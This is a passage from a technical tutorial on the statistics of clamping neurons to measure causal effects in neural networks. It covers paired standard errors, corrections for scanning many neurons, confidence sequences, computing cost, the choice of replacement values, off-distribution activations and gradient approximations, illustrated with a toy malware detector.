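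*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* uses the full, unfiltered evaluation set, while Ahmad and colleagues use samples of one class at a time because they want to find the neurons behind that class. If M is accuracy, a debugger who uses only the inputs that the network gets wrong will get a one-sided result, because accuracy on those inputs is already 0 without clamping and no clamp can lower it.

In the toy detector, suppose C and D are malware, A and B are harmless, and the threshold is 0.6. Without clamping, the detector misclassifies only C, which scores 0.500. Clamping y1 to either 1 or 2 corrects this error, so the two values look equally good on C alone. On all four samples, the detector makes no errors under do(y1 = 1), but under do(y1 = 2) it gives A and B scores of 0.881 and flags both as malware.

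The samples may also be synthetic. In the fairness experiments with CARE, Sun and colleagues generated inputs by assuming that the features are independent and normally distributed. Real census records don't fit these assumptions (age and marital status are related, for example), so the resulting averages describe a somewhat artificial population.

### Standard errors for paired runs

Until now, the four toy samples have been the entire input distribution, so there has been no sampling error. We can see how large that error might be by treating the samples as a random draw from a larger population.

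Let d_i be the difference in score on sample i between the two clamps, and s_d the standard deviation of these differences. The standard error of the average effect is

SE(paired) = s_d / √n

The toy differences are 0.381, 0.381, 0.381 and 0.462, so s_d = 0.041 and the standard error is 0.041/√4 = 0.020. An analyst who treats the two sets of runs as independent would combine their separate standard errors:

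SE(independent) = √(SE₀² + SE₁²) = √(0.090² + 0.093²) = 0.130

This is more than six times as large, from the same eight scores. The scores vary a lot between samples, but C scores highest under both clamps and A and B lowest, and taking differences within each sample removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation between the two:

SE(paired) = √(SE₀² + SE₁² − 2·ρ·SE₀·SE₁)

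Here ρ is the correlation between the scores in the two runs, which is 0.98 in the toy case. Miller discusses comparing two language models on the same questions, and calls the reduction "free" because it needs no extra data. The reduction is even larger with clamping, since the two "models" differ in only one neuron.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the paired standard error is 0 when the paired values are perfectly correlated and have equal spread. This happens in the toy detector when M is the logit. Raising y1 from 0 to 1 adds exactly 2 to the logit on every sample, so the paired standard error is 0, whereas the independent formula gives 0.68.

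Pairing reduces the standard error only when the correlation is positive, as a similar formula in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows, and the choice of reference affects the correlation. The effect of do(y1 = 1) relative to the natural run is +0.135. The correlation between the natural and clamped scores is only 0.49, because the natural scores vary with y1 and the clamped scores do not. The paired standard error is 0.149, compared with 0.194 for independent runs. Four samples are therefore enough to show that raising y1 from 0 to 1 increases the score, but too few to show that fixing y1 at 1 increases it relative to the natural run.

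For large n, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With four samples, the multiplier should be about 3.2, from the t distribution, if the differences are roughly normal.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) measured the same 35 images with and without ablation of channels in an image model. It reports a paired version of Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by s_d, of 0.849, with a 95% interval from 0.553 to 1.239. The mean difference is about five standard errors from zero (0.849 × √35), so the ablation clearly had an effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimated reduction is 43.8%, with an interval from 23.4% to 180.2%. A paired d mostly measures how consistent an effect is across samples. In the toy detector it is nearly 10 for an effect of 0.401, and it would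 still be nearly 10 if every difference were a hundred times smaller.

To estimate an effect to within ±h at 95% confidence, one needs about

n = (1.96 · s_d / h)²

samples, with s_d taken from a pilot run. For ±0.01 in the toy detector this gives 64 samples, against 2,585 per clamp with independent runs.

Some published shortcuts for this calculation are wrong by a factor of two. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that analysts can make this error by multiplying a standard calculator's per-group sample size by 1 − ρ. When both runs have variance σ², the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the shortcut omits the factor of 2. In the paper's example, which compares accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028 and the shortcut gives half of that.

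All these formulas assume independent samples, but a test set for faked speech may contain fifty clips of the same speaker, and a malware set may contain many variants of one program. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. The calculation is the same for clamping experiments, with d_i as the score.

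### Ranking thousands of neurons

When we scan every neuron and report the largest effects, some of them can be false discoveries, and a single neuron's standard error does not account for this. False discoveries come from neurons that raise the score on some inputs and lower it on others, with a true average effect near zero. A neuron with no influence at all cannot cause one, because the network is deterministic and the measured effect is exactly zero on every sample.

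If 10,000 neurons each have a true average effect of zero, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 500 of them. If their errors were independent, the largest estimate would typically be about four standard errors from zero, which would look like very strong evidence of an effect if that neuron were the only one tested.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate δ by the number of neurons K. Asiaee recommends it for scans. With δ = 0.05 and K = 10,000, an effect has to be 4.56 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Keeping the same precision then takes 5.4 times as many samples. The correction is valid even though the neurons share the same test samples, but it is stricter than necessary when many neurons have real effects. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share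 of false positives among the reported neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues test each node separately at the 5% level. The last hidden layer of their digit classifier has 84 nodes, so about four would pass by chance if none had an average effect. Sensibly, they find the important nodes on one part of the data and evaluate the resulting explanations on another. Separate data also helps in estimating the size of effects, because the largest estimate is probably due partly to chance and tends to be too high. Re-measuring that neuron's effect on fresh samples removes this bias.

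Rankings can be unstable even when the individual estimates are fairly good. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact causal effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The standard deviation of an effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. They call such an effect "volatile", but by the formula above, about 96 independent inputs would be enough to estimate its average to within 10% of the true value.

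A list of neurons chosen by applying a cutoff to these averages can change with the sample of inputs. Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs with replacement (a bootstrap) and repeated the whole search on each resample. They compared the selected sets of connections using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in either set. The index averaged 0.561 across their models and tasks. Those searches used gradient approximations, which add noise, so exact clamping might well give more consistent selections. But with a cutoff such as CARE's top 10%, the selection still depends on the order of the neurons near the cutoff, whose average effects often differ only slightly.

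They suggest running at least 100 resamples and tentatively treat an average index above 0.8 as stable. For clamping, the check takes almost no extra compute, because resampling the stored differences requires no new runs of the network. In the toy detector, raising y1 from 0 to 1 has a larger effect than raising y2 from 0 to 1 on every sample, so no resample could reverse their order.

### Looking at the results while the runs continue

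Experimenters usually check the estimate as they collect samples, say after 100 and again after 200, and stop when the interval excludes zero, rather than fixing n in advance. Each check is another chance for a false positive, so the real error rate is higher than the nominal 5%.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the intervals contain the true mean, so the experimenter can look at the results after every run and stop whenever she likes.

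The basic version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. For an n fixed in advance, the half-width of the interval is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

To allow the interval to be checked repeatedly as n grows, the method uses a separate error rate at each n, δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²). These rates add up to δ over all n. At n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this correction increases the half-width from 0.030 to 0.070.

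Hoeffding intervals are wide because they allow for the worst possible spread. The second version adapts to the observed spread using an imaginary gambler. For each candidate value m of the true mean, the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. He chooses a stake λ using only earlier scores, and after a score B his money is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m). If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rejects every m at which he reaches 20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. For instance, if every score is 0.9, a gambler betting against m = 0.5 at the maximum stake of 0.5 gains 20% each time and passes 20 units after 17 scores.

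Asiaee tested both versions on two kinds of claim:

| Claim | Runs needed with Hoeffding | Runs needed with betting |
|---|---|---|
| A digit classifier with half of one layer removed agrees with the original under at least 90% of interventions | 1,141 | 64 |
| Restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the undamaged behaviour | 1,875 | 102 |
| The same 13 heads recover at least 95% | more than 2,000 | 357 |

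The paper puts the overall saving at 10 to 30 times compared with Hoeffding sequences, rather than with the ordinary intervals that most researchers would use. The scores also varied little because they were close to their upper limit of 1, and betting gains most when variation is low. The saving would probably be smaller for effects that differ more between inputs.

In a coverage test with 500 runs per configuration, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, always at or above the nominal rate. The Hoeffding intervals contained it in every run, which shows how conservative they are.

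The experimenter can also sample adaptively, favoring interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. A plain average would then overrepresent those interventions. To correct for this, the experimenter draws a share 1 − α of the interventions from the original distribution and the rest from the adaptive one, and weights each score by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 for α = 0.3.

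Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 runs to show that a poor abstraction had a fidelity below 0.70, while the better of the two adaptive schemes needed 118. To certify a borderline abstraction at 0.90, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 runs, and the adaptive schemes needed 1,708 and 3,800. Each median comes from five random seeds, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the results give little reason to prefer adaptive sampling for speed.

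Adaptive sampling is relevant when the quantity is an average over many values of γ, as in the range average. An average causal effect at one γ involves only one intervention, which leaves nothing to adapt. Repeated looks at the data and paired differences are useful in both cases. When M is a probability, the differences lie between −1 and 1, so the experimenter first rescales them to between 0 and 1. Logits are unbounded, so they need clipping or additional assumptions.

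The guarantee can require many more samples. To estimate the toy effect to within ±0.01, a Hoeffding interval with n fixed in advance requires 73,778 samples, while the normal formula gives 64. The normal formula relies on an estimated s_d and on n being large enough, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes only independent samples and a bounded score.

### Computing cost

The number of clamped runs is

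samples × clamped values × neurons

plus one natural run per sample. With 1,000 samples, 10 values and 10,000 neurons, this is 100 million runs.

In their running example, Sun and colleagues analysed a network of 139 neurons on 12,400 samples in 120 seconds, using a dual-core computer with 8 GB of memory. If they clamped each neuron to one value on every sample, they made about 1.7 million runs, or some 14,000 per second. Zhang and Sun, who clamp each neuron to several values, report times between 106 and 553 seconds for networks with 124 hidden neurons.

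Zhang and Sun's networks show how much an experimenter can save by storing the natural run and recomputing only the later layers. They have hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons and 2 outputs. With 12 inputs, a full run takes 3,496 multiplications, and clamping each of the 124 hidden neurons once on one sample takes:

| Method | Multiplications | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole network each time | 433,504 | 100% |
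| Recompute only the later layers | 199,392 | 46% |
| Also update the next layer's stored sums | 52,328 | 12% |

Clamping a neuron changes only one input to the next layer. Each sum in that layer changes by the neuron's weight in that sum times (γ − y), so for the last row, the program adjusts the stored sums instead of recomputing them. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this replaces 2,048 multiplications with 32.

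This approach uses more memory. At 4 bytes per number, storing all 124 hidden values for 12,400 samples takes about 6 MB, which is negligible. But the traffic-sign classifier in Sun and colleagues' experiments has 107,595 neurons, and storing their values for its 12,600 test images would take 5.4 GB. Processing one layer or one batch of images at a time keeps memory use manageable.

Computing time is the harder limit. Clamping every neuron of the traffic-sign classifier once on every test image would require 1.36 billion runs. That would take about 26 hours at the speed of the small census network, and each run of an image classifier takes far longer. Sun and colleagues scanned only the fully connected layers near the output. Their scan took 80 seconds, but it risked missing a fault in an earlier layer.

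Gradient approximations avoid most of the runs needed to scan a whole network, but they are less accurate. Another option that Asiaee mentions is to stop sampling neurons once they clearly don't rank among the top ones. An experimenter might run all neurons on 100 samples, drop those whose intervals lie entirely below the current leaders, and spend the remaining runs on the rest. Because the experimenter looks at the results before sampling ends, the intervals should come from a confidence sequence, with the error rate divided among all the neurons in the original scan.

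## Which values to clamp the neuron to

Clamping works with any value of γ, so the experimenter has to choose one, and the choice can determine the result. In the toy detector, y1 has the values 0, 1, 0 and 2 on samples A to D, and the natural mean score is 0.518. The table shows seven plausible interventions on y1 and their effects relative to that mean. Where the replacement varies, the figures are averages over its possible values.

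| What replaces y1 | Mean score | Average effect | Average absolute change per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | −0.266 | 0.266 |
| Its mean, 0.75 | 0.549 | +0.031 | 0.257 |
| The value from a randomly drawn test sample | 0.520 | +0.002 | 0.296 |
| 0, 1 and 2 in turn | 0.610 | +0.092 | 0.306 |
| A uniform draw between 0 and 2 | 0.629 | +0.111 | 0.299 |
| y1 + 1 | 0.814 | +0.296 | 0.296 |
| 0.68, a constant chosen to disturb the scores least | 0.518 | 0 | 0.260 |

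All seven interventions change the individual scores by similar amounts, between 0.26 and 0.31 on average, ignoring sign. The average effects range from −0.266 to +0.296 because increases and decreases cancel to different degrees. An analyst who resampled y1 and looked only at the average effect of +0.002 would conclude that y1 hardly matters, although it has the larger weight of the two neurons.

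### What each choice measures

A neuron clamped to zero adds nothing to any later sum, so the result shows what the network would do without it. Zero is also an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron such as y1, which is 0 on half the samples. Some other neurons, such as sigmoid neurons, always output values above 0. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying networks, calls zero "not entirely principled" because it has no inherent meaning as an activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same objection.

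Clamping a neuron to its mean removes the neuron's information about the particular input but keeps its average level. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, clamping it to its mean changes nothing, but clamping it to zero may change a lot, because training fitted the later layers to a constant 5. The mean depends on the inputs used to compute it. Mueller and colleagues mention task data and general text as options, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses corrupted versions of the task's inputs.

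Resampling sets the neuron to the value it takes on another randomly drawn sample. Each value occurs as often as before but no longer depends on the input. Each draw is a hard intervention, so the result is an average of the curve m(γ), weighted by how often each value occurs. If the curve is already known, this average can be computed without new runs: (2 · 0.252 + 0.653 + 0.924)/4 = 0.520.

Mean clamping and resampling are both poor choices if you report only the signed average change in the logit. Both keep the average of y1 at 0.75, so neither changes the mean logit, whatever y1's weight is. They work better if you report the average absolute change.

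Clamping the neuron to a grid of values over its range shows how the output responds at each one. Zhang and Sun take the range from the training samples and leave the number of grid intervals as a parameter. The average over the grid depends on that number. For y1, the average is 0.610 with three points, 0.625 with eleven, and 0.629 with uniform draws, which a very fine grid approximates. Grids and uniform draws also don't weight values by how common they are. Half the samples have y1 = 0, but the three-point grid gives that value a weight of a third.

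CARE's definition doesn't specify the value to clamp a neuron to, so anyone reproducing its rankings has to take the value from the code. The public code is in sunbingsmu's GitHub repository *care*. The repository has scripts named causal_analysis.py for the backdoor and safety tasks, and refers users to a separate tool, Socrates, for fairness.

The clamped value can also come from a matched input. To find the neurons behind subject–verb agreement, Mueller and colleagues suggest running the model on "The key" with a neuron clamped to its value on "The keys". The two inputs differ only in grammatical number, so the test is precise, but it misses neurons that matter to the task in other ways. Clamping to zero or the mean can instead pick out neurons that have no general role in agreement. For example, clamping a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely relative to "are".

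### Adding an offset to a silent neuron

SODA's soft intervention, a·y + b with a = b = 1, shows what would happen if the neuron were somewhat more active than it is.

Sun and colleagues chose this method because the neurons responsible for a backdoor may be inactive on the data available to the defender. If no clean test image contains a green car, a neuron that responds to green cars may be 0 on every sample. Its mean, resampled values and observed range are then all 0, so clamping to any of them has no effect. Multiplying 0 by a still gives 0, so the offset b is needed to change the activation. The method also needs only one altered run per sample, whereas a grid needs one for each value.

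One drawback is that an offset of 1 is a large change for some neurons and a small one for others. Suppose an engineer multiplies y1 by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10. The detector computes the same scores as before, but adding 1 to the neuron raises the mean score by only 0.033 instead of 0.296. Clamping to zero, the mean, a resampled value or a point on the observed range would give the same result in both versions. Measuring the offset in units of the neuron's own standard deviation would fix this, except for a silent neuron, whose standard deviation is 0.

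### Choosing the constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that clamping can make an output worse in two ways. It deletes the information that the neuron carried about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the network needs the neuron. For example, setting y1 to 0 on sample D deletes the information that y1 was high, but it also gives y1 the value it has on an input without the evidence that made it high.

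They therefore use the constant with the lowest average loss, where the loss compares the clamped output with the natural one. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the average loss of a random replacement is an average of the constants' losses, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

In the toy detector, with cross-entropy as the loss, the best constant for y1 is about 0.68. It adds 0.189 to the loss, compared with 0.191 for the mean, 0.377 for zero and 0.452 for resampling. The derivative of the average loss with respect to γ is 2·(m(γ) − 0.518), so at the best constant the mean score m(γ) equals the natural mean, 0.518, and the average causal effect is exactly zero. This follows because y1 feeds the logit directly, and it need not hold for neurons in earlier layers. An experimenter who optimises the constant should still report the increase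 in loss, because the optimisation may have removed the average effect.

Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2 small on a task where the model names the person who received something. They replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (groups of neurons inside a layer), not single neurons. As a benchmark, they used each component's output on the same prompt with different names, which preserves most of the context.

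| Replacement | Loss from the optimal constant as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant has the lowest loss almost by definition, so the interesting result is how much lower its loss is. For the median component, Li and Janson attribute nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero clamping to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero too aggressive, since a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when zero was the replacement value. The paper suggests this happens because zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones off-distribution.

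The results differ for small image classifiers. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found clamping to zero significantly less damaging than clamping to the mean. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zero did less harm in networks trained with dropout, but that the mean was sometimes better in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

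One plausible explanation is that many neurons in such classifiers are often zero, and dropout trains the network to work when some of them are. The output of an attention head is rarely zero in every coordinate. So the language-model results are not a strong reason to avoid clamping a ReLU detector to zero. A better guide is how often the neuron is naturally at or near 0, which is easy to check.

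### Off-distribution activations

An off-distribution activation is a neuron value, or a combination of values, that the network does not produce on ordinary inputs. The easiest case to spot is a value outside the neuron's usual range. In the toy detector, y1 never exceeds 2, so do(y1 = 6) is off-distribution. It pushes every score above 0.9999 and gives an average effect of +0.482.

A combination can also be unnatural when every value in it is ordinary. Under do(y1 = 2), sample C has y1 = 2 and y2 = 2. Both values occur in the test set, but never together, so checking each neuron's range would miss the problem. Clamping y1 to zero creates a pair not found in the test set only for sample D. Resampling creates one in 7 of the 16 possible draws, even though every replacement is a value that y1 takes. The mean clamp creates one for all four samples, because y1 is never 0.75.

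It is hard to clamp a neuron without producing an unnatural combination of activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations eventually gives a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes, in which every combination of values is allowed. For example, suppose the natural pairs of activations for two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Each neuron's maximum is r above its value at the centre, so combining the two maxima gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

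To see why this might matter, extend the toy detector with another neuron:

z = ReLU(y1 + y2 − 3)

M = sigmoid(2·y1 + y2 − 2 − 5·z)

On the four samples, y1 + y2 is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so z is always 0 and every natural score is the same as before. Clamping y1 gives:

| γ | Effect in the original detector | Effect in the extended detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.266 | −0.266 |
| 1 | +0.135 | +0.135 |
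| 2 | +0.406 | +0.228 |
| 6 | +0.482 | −0.515 |

The two detectors agree on every ordinary input, but the effect of do(y1 = 6) has opposite signs in them. Both effects are correct, since each describes what the function computes when y1 is 6, and the definition of do(y = γ) does not require γ to be likely. Critics of clamping can still fairly object that such an effect describes behaviour the network never shows.

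I think both sides are right, about different claims. The effect at γ = 6 could support a claim about what an attacker would achieve with an input that drives y1 up to 6, but not the claim that y1 raises scores on ordinary files. SODA deliberately goes beyond the clean data because it looks for neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that the harm depends on the claim. Some departures are harmless for most purposes, such as clamping a neuron to 1,000 when it has no outgoing connections. Others activate what they call hidden pathways, like z, which are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output under an intervention.

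### Can an experimenter detect a hidden pathway?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Like z, the pathways had no effect on any test prompt. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions, mostly patches and shifts along a direction rather than clamps to a constant. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions produced the intended answer only because of the pathways.

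On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones worked worse than guessing. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

Checking the later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with every later neuron restricted to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the extended toy detector, z is always 0 in natural runs. Holding z at 0 under do(y1 = 2) changes sample C's score from 0.269 to 0.982, which reveals the pathway through z. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range.

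Unnatural combinations of activations remain difficult, even when each neuron stays within its natural range. When Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 existing neurons in this way, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moved the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but it was close to guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

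Hidden pathways may be rare. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. For that intervention, Liu and Chen excluded the genuine direction, and an optimiser then searched for another that would produce the intended answer. Searching a wide grid for the γ with the largest effect might carry a similar risk. The test can't rule out pathways that consist only of unnatural combinations.

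### Estimating effects from natural runs alone

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) avoided off-distribution activations by not intervening. They wanted to know which parts of two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, were responsible for toxic responses. They ran each prompt once, recorded the activations of every MLP block and had GPT-4 label the response as toxic or not. About 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic.

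Their target is an average indirect effect: how much toxicity would change if the prompt stayed the same but a block had the activations that a different prompt would cause. They estimate it by reweighting the recorded responses. For prompts i and j, the weight on response i is equivalent, by Bayes' rule, to

[P(activations of i | prompt j, topic) / P(activations of i | prompt i, topic)] × [P(prompt i) / P(prompt i | topic)]

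The first factor is large when the activations recorded for prompt i would be more typical of prompt j. The second adjusts for the topic of conversation, which influences both the prompt and the chance of a toxic response. Without this adjustment, a block that only responds to politics could appear to cause toxicity. Fotouhi and colleagues grouped the prompts into three topics. After they adjusted for topic, the effect was spread more evenly over the blocks, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

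The method has a similar missing-combination problem. A prompt determines its activations, so the probability of seeing prompt i's activations with prompt j may be zero, and the weights then become extreme. Fotouhi and colleagues compress the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each to make overlap more likely, and they limit the most extreme terms. The estimate therefore depends on statistical assumptions that clamping does not need. They leave for future work a test of whether masking the identified units reduces toxicity.

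Adjusting for topic is necessary only when comparing different prompts. A clamping experiment does not need it, because the topic is the same with and without the intervention. A neuron's effect may still differ between topics, which is a reason to report it separately for each topic.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the intervention and to judge whether it resembles ordinary behaviour:

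- The clamped value, or the rule that produced it, and whether it replaced the neuron before or after the activation function.
- The inputs behind any mean, range or resampled value, with the number of grid points or draws.
- The average absolute change per sample, next to the signed effect.
- The share of runs that put the clamped neuron, or any later neuron, outside its natural range. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in different contexts. Given Liu and Chen's results, a small distance should not count as proof that the network is using its normal mechanism.
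- The result with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero for its main experiments and repeated them with the mean.

For the toy detector, the entry might read: "We clamped y1 to 0 after the ReLU on all four samples. The mean score fell by 0.266 relative to the natural run, and the mean absolute change was also 0.266. With y1 clamped, one of the four samples had a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Clamping y1 to its mean over the same samples, 0.75, raised the mean score by 0.031, with a mean absolute change of 0.257."

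## Faster approximations from Taylor expansions, regression and gradients

Clamping each of 10,000 neurons to 10 values on 1,000 samples takes 100 million runs. An experimenter can cut this number by clamping to fewer values, replacing the samples with summary statistics, or using derivatives to estimate the effects of all neurons at once.

Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, take the first route. They argue that the full average causal effect requires too much computation for large language models. Their toolkit, Casper, clamps each neuron only to 0 and averages the absolute change in the logits over the prompts. For the toy detector's logit, this gives 1.5 for y1 and 0.75 for y2. These values are exact, but they measure a narrower quantity, which leaves out the sign of the effect and what happens at other values of γ. Casper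 also still needs a run for every neuron and prompt.

### Expanding the network around the average activations

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the samples with their means and covariances. They do this for input features, but the derivation is the same for a hidden layer. Let h be the list of values in the layer, including y, and g the function that the later layers compute, so that M = g(h). Let μ be the list of average values under the clamp, with γ in y's place. The second-order Taylor expansion of g around μ is

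g(h) ≈ g(μ) + Σ_j g_j·(h_j − μ_j) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk·(h_j − μ_j)·(h_k − μ_k)

Here g_j is the first derivative of g with respect to h_j, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, all taken at μ. Now average both sides over the inputs. The middle term disappears because the average of h_j − μ_j is zero, and the products in the last term become covariances:

m(γ) ≈ g(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk·Cov(h_j, h_k)

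Estimating the interventional mean therefore requires one forward pass from μ, the Hessian at μ and a covariance matrix. In the toy detector, y2 has mean 0.75 and variance 0.6875. Under do(y1 = 1), the logit at the mean is 2 + 0.75 − 2 = 0.75, which gives a score of 0.679. The score's second derivative with respect to y2 is −0.078 there, so the estimated interventional mean is 0.679 − ½·0.078·0.6875 = 0.652.

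| γ | Score at the mean | With the second-order term | Clamping all four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 0.256 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 0.679 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.924 |

This is very good for a formula that doesn't use individual samples. However, the derivation assumes that the network is smooth above the hidden layer, as the toy detector is. A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The extended toy detector has the ReLU neuron z = ReLU(y1 + y2 − 3) above its hidden layer. Under do(y1 = 2), the average point has y1 + y2 = 2.75, so z is 0 there and the estimate is still 0.923. But sample C has y1 + y2 = 4, which activates z, and the true mean is 0.746. Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves use a ReLU network in their experiment on iris flowers.

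The standard error of a mean over sampled inputs does not depend on the number of features, and for a score between 0 and 1 it is at most about 0.005 with 10,000 samples. One of the reasons given for the Taylor expansion, that averaging over sampled inputs has a high variance when there are many features, is therefore not a strong argument. The Taylor estimate also has a bias that more samples would not remove.

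### Why the clamp leaves the other means unchanged

The method saves time because the experimenter computes the means and covariances once, from natural runs, and reuses them for every clamp. Only the clamped feature's entries change. Its mean becomes γ, and its variance and covariances become 0.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove this from the causal graph. Two input features can be connected through a shared outside cause or through an output that both influence. Clamping a feature cuts the arrows into it, which removes the first connection. The second creates no dependence between the features unless the analyst selects samples by that output. The other features therefore keep their natural distribution.

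For a hidden neuron, the earlier layers act as the shared outside cause. The layer can replace the input under the same two conditions that make m(γ) a partial dependence function: h includes any values that skip the layer, and nothing else in h depends on y.

Recurrent networks that feed their outputs back as inputs violate the second condition, because clamping a neuron at one time step changes later inputs. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun every training sequence with the clamp to get new means and covariances, which removes most of the method's speed advantage.

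In a feedforward network, computing the Hessian takes about one backward pass (a sweep from the output back through the layers that computes derivatives) for each neuron in the layer, and the Hessian must be recomputed for each γ. With 64 neurons and 12,400 samples, this takes 64 backward passes instead of 12,400 clamped runs. Plain clamping takes less computation when there are more neurons than samples.

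For larger inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian. They split the covariance matrix into independent directions v_r, each scaled by the standard deviation along it, and estimate the curvature along each direction from three outputs:

[g(μ + εv_r) + g(μ − εv_r) − 2·g(μ)] / ε²

The sum over the directions equals the double sum in the formula for m(γ). Each computation took 0.04 seconds this way on a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 3.04 seconds with the exact Hessian. The results agreed almost perfectly. Both methods compute the second-order term, so these results don't show how either compares with clamping. The calculation used ε = 10^(−6), which makes the numerator roughly 10^(−12) times the curvature. An implementation in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, would need a larger ε.

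### Causal regressors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues fit a polynomial in γ, called a causal regressor, to the interventional means at several evenly spaced values. They choose its degree by Bayesian model selection, which penalises needless complexity. The polynomial then gives m(γ) at any other value without further runs, and integrating it gives the average over the range, which they use as their reference value. The fit also includes an uncertainty estimate, which the experimenter can use to decide where to add more clamped values.

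A causal regressor is fitted to the results of interventions, so unlike a regression on natural runs, it is free of confounding. It works equally well with means from actual clamping.

A quadratic through the toy detector's means at 0, 1 and 2 is

m(γ) ≈ 0.252 + 0.466·γ − 0.065·γ²

The approximation's average over the range is 0.631, close to the true 0.629. At γ = 0.5 it gives 0.469 instead of 0.442, so it is less reliable for single values. At γ = 3 it gives 1.065, which is impossible for a probability, so it should not be used outside the fitted range.

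### The gradient estimate

The cheapest approximation expands M in the clamped neuron itself, around its natural value on each sample:

M(y = γ) − M(natural) ≈ (γ − y)·∂M/∂y

One forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every neuron in the network. The same derivatives work for all ten values of γ, so the example with 100 million clamped runs would need only 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

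In the toy detector, ∂M/∂y1 is 2·M·(1 − M). For do(y1 = 1), the estimates are:

| Sample | True effect | Gradient estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.381 | +0.210 | −0.171 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +0.381 | +0.500 | +0.119 |
| D | −0.222 | −0.090 | +0.131 |
| Mean | +0.135 | +0.155 | +0.020 |

The average looks accurate only because the errors offset one another. Sample A starts where the sigmoid is flat and moves into a steeper part, so its gradient understates the effect. Sample C starts at the steepest point, so its gradient overstates the effect. The errors might not cancel with a different mix of samples.

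The estimated average effect is a straight line in γ, while the true curve levels off:

| γ | True average effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.266 | −0.170 |
| 1 | +0.135 | +0.155 |
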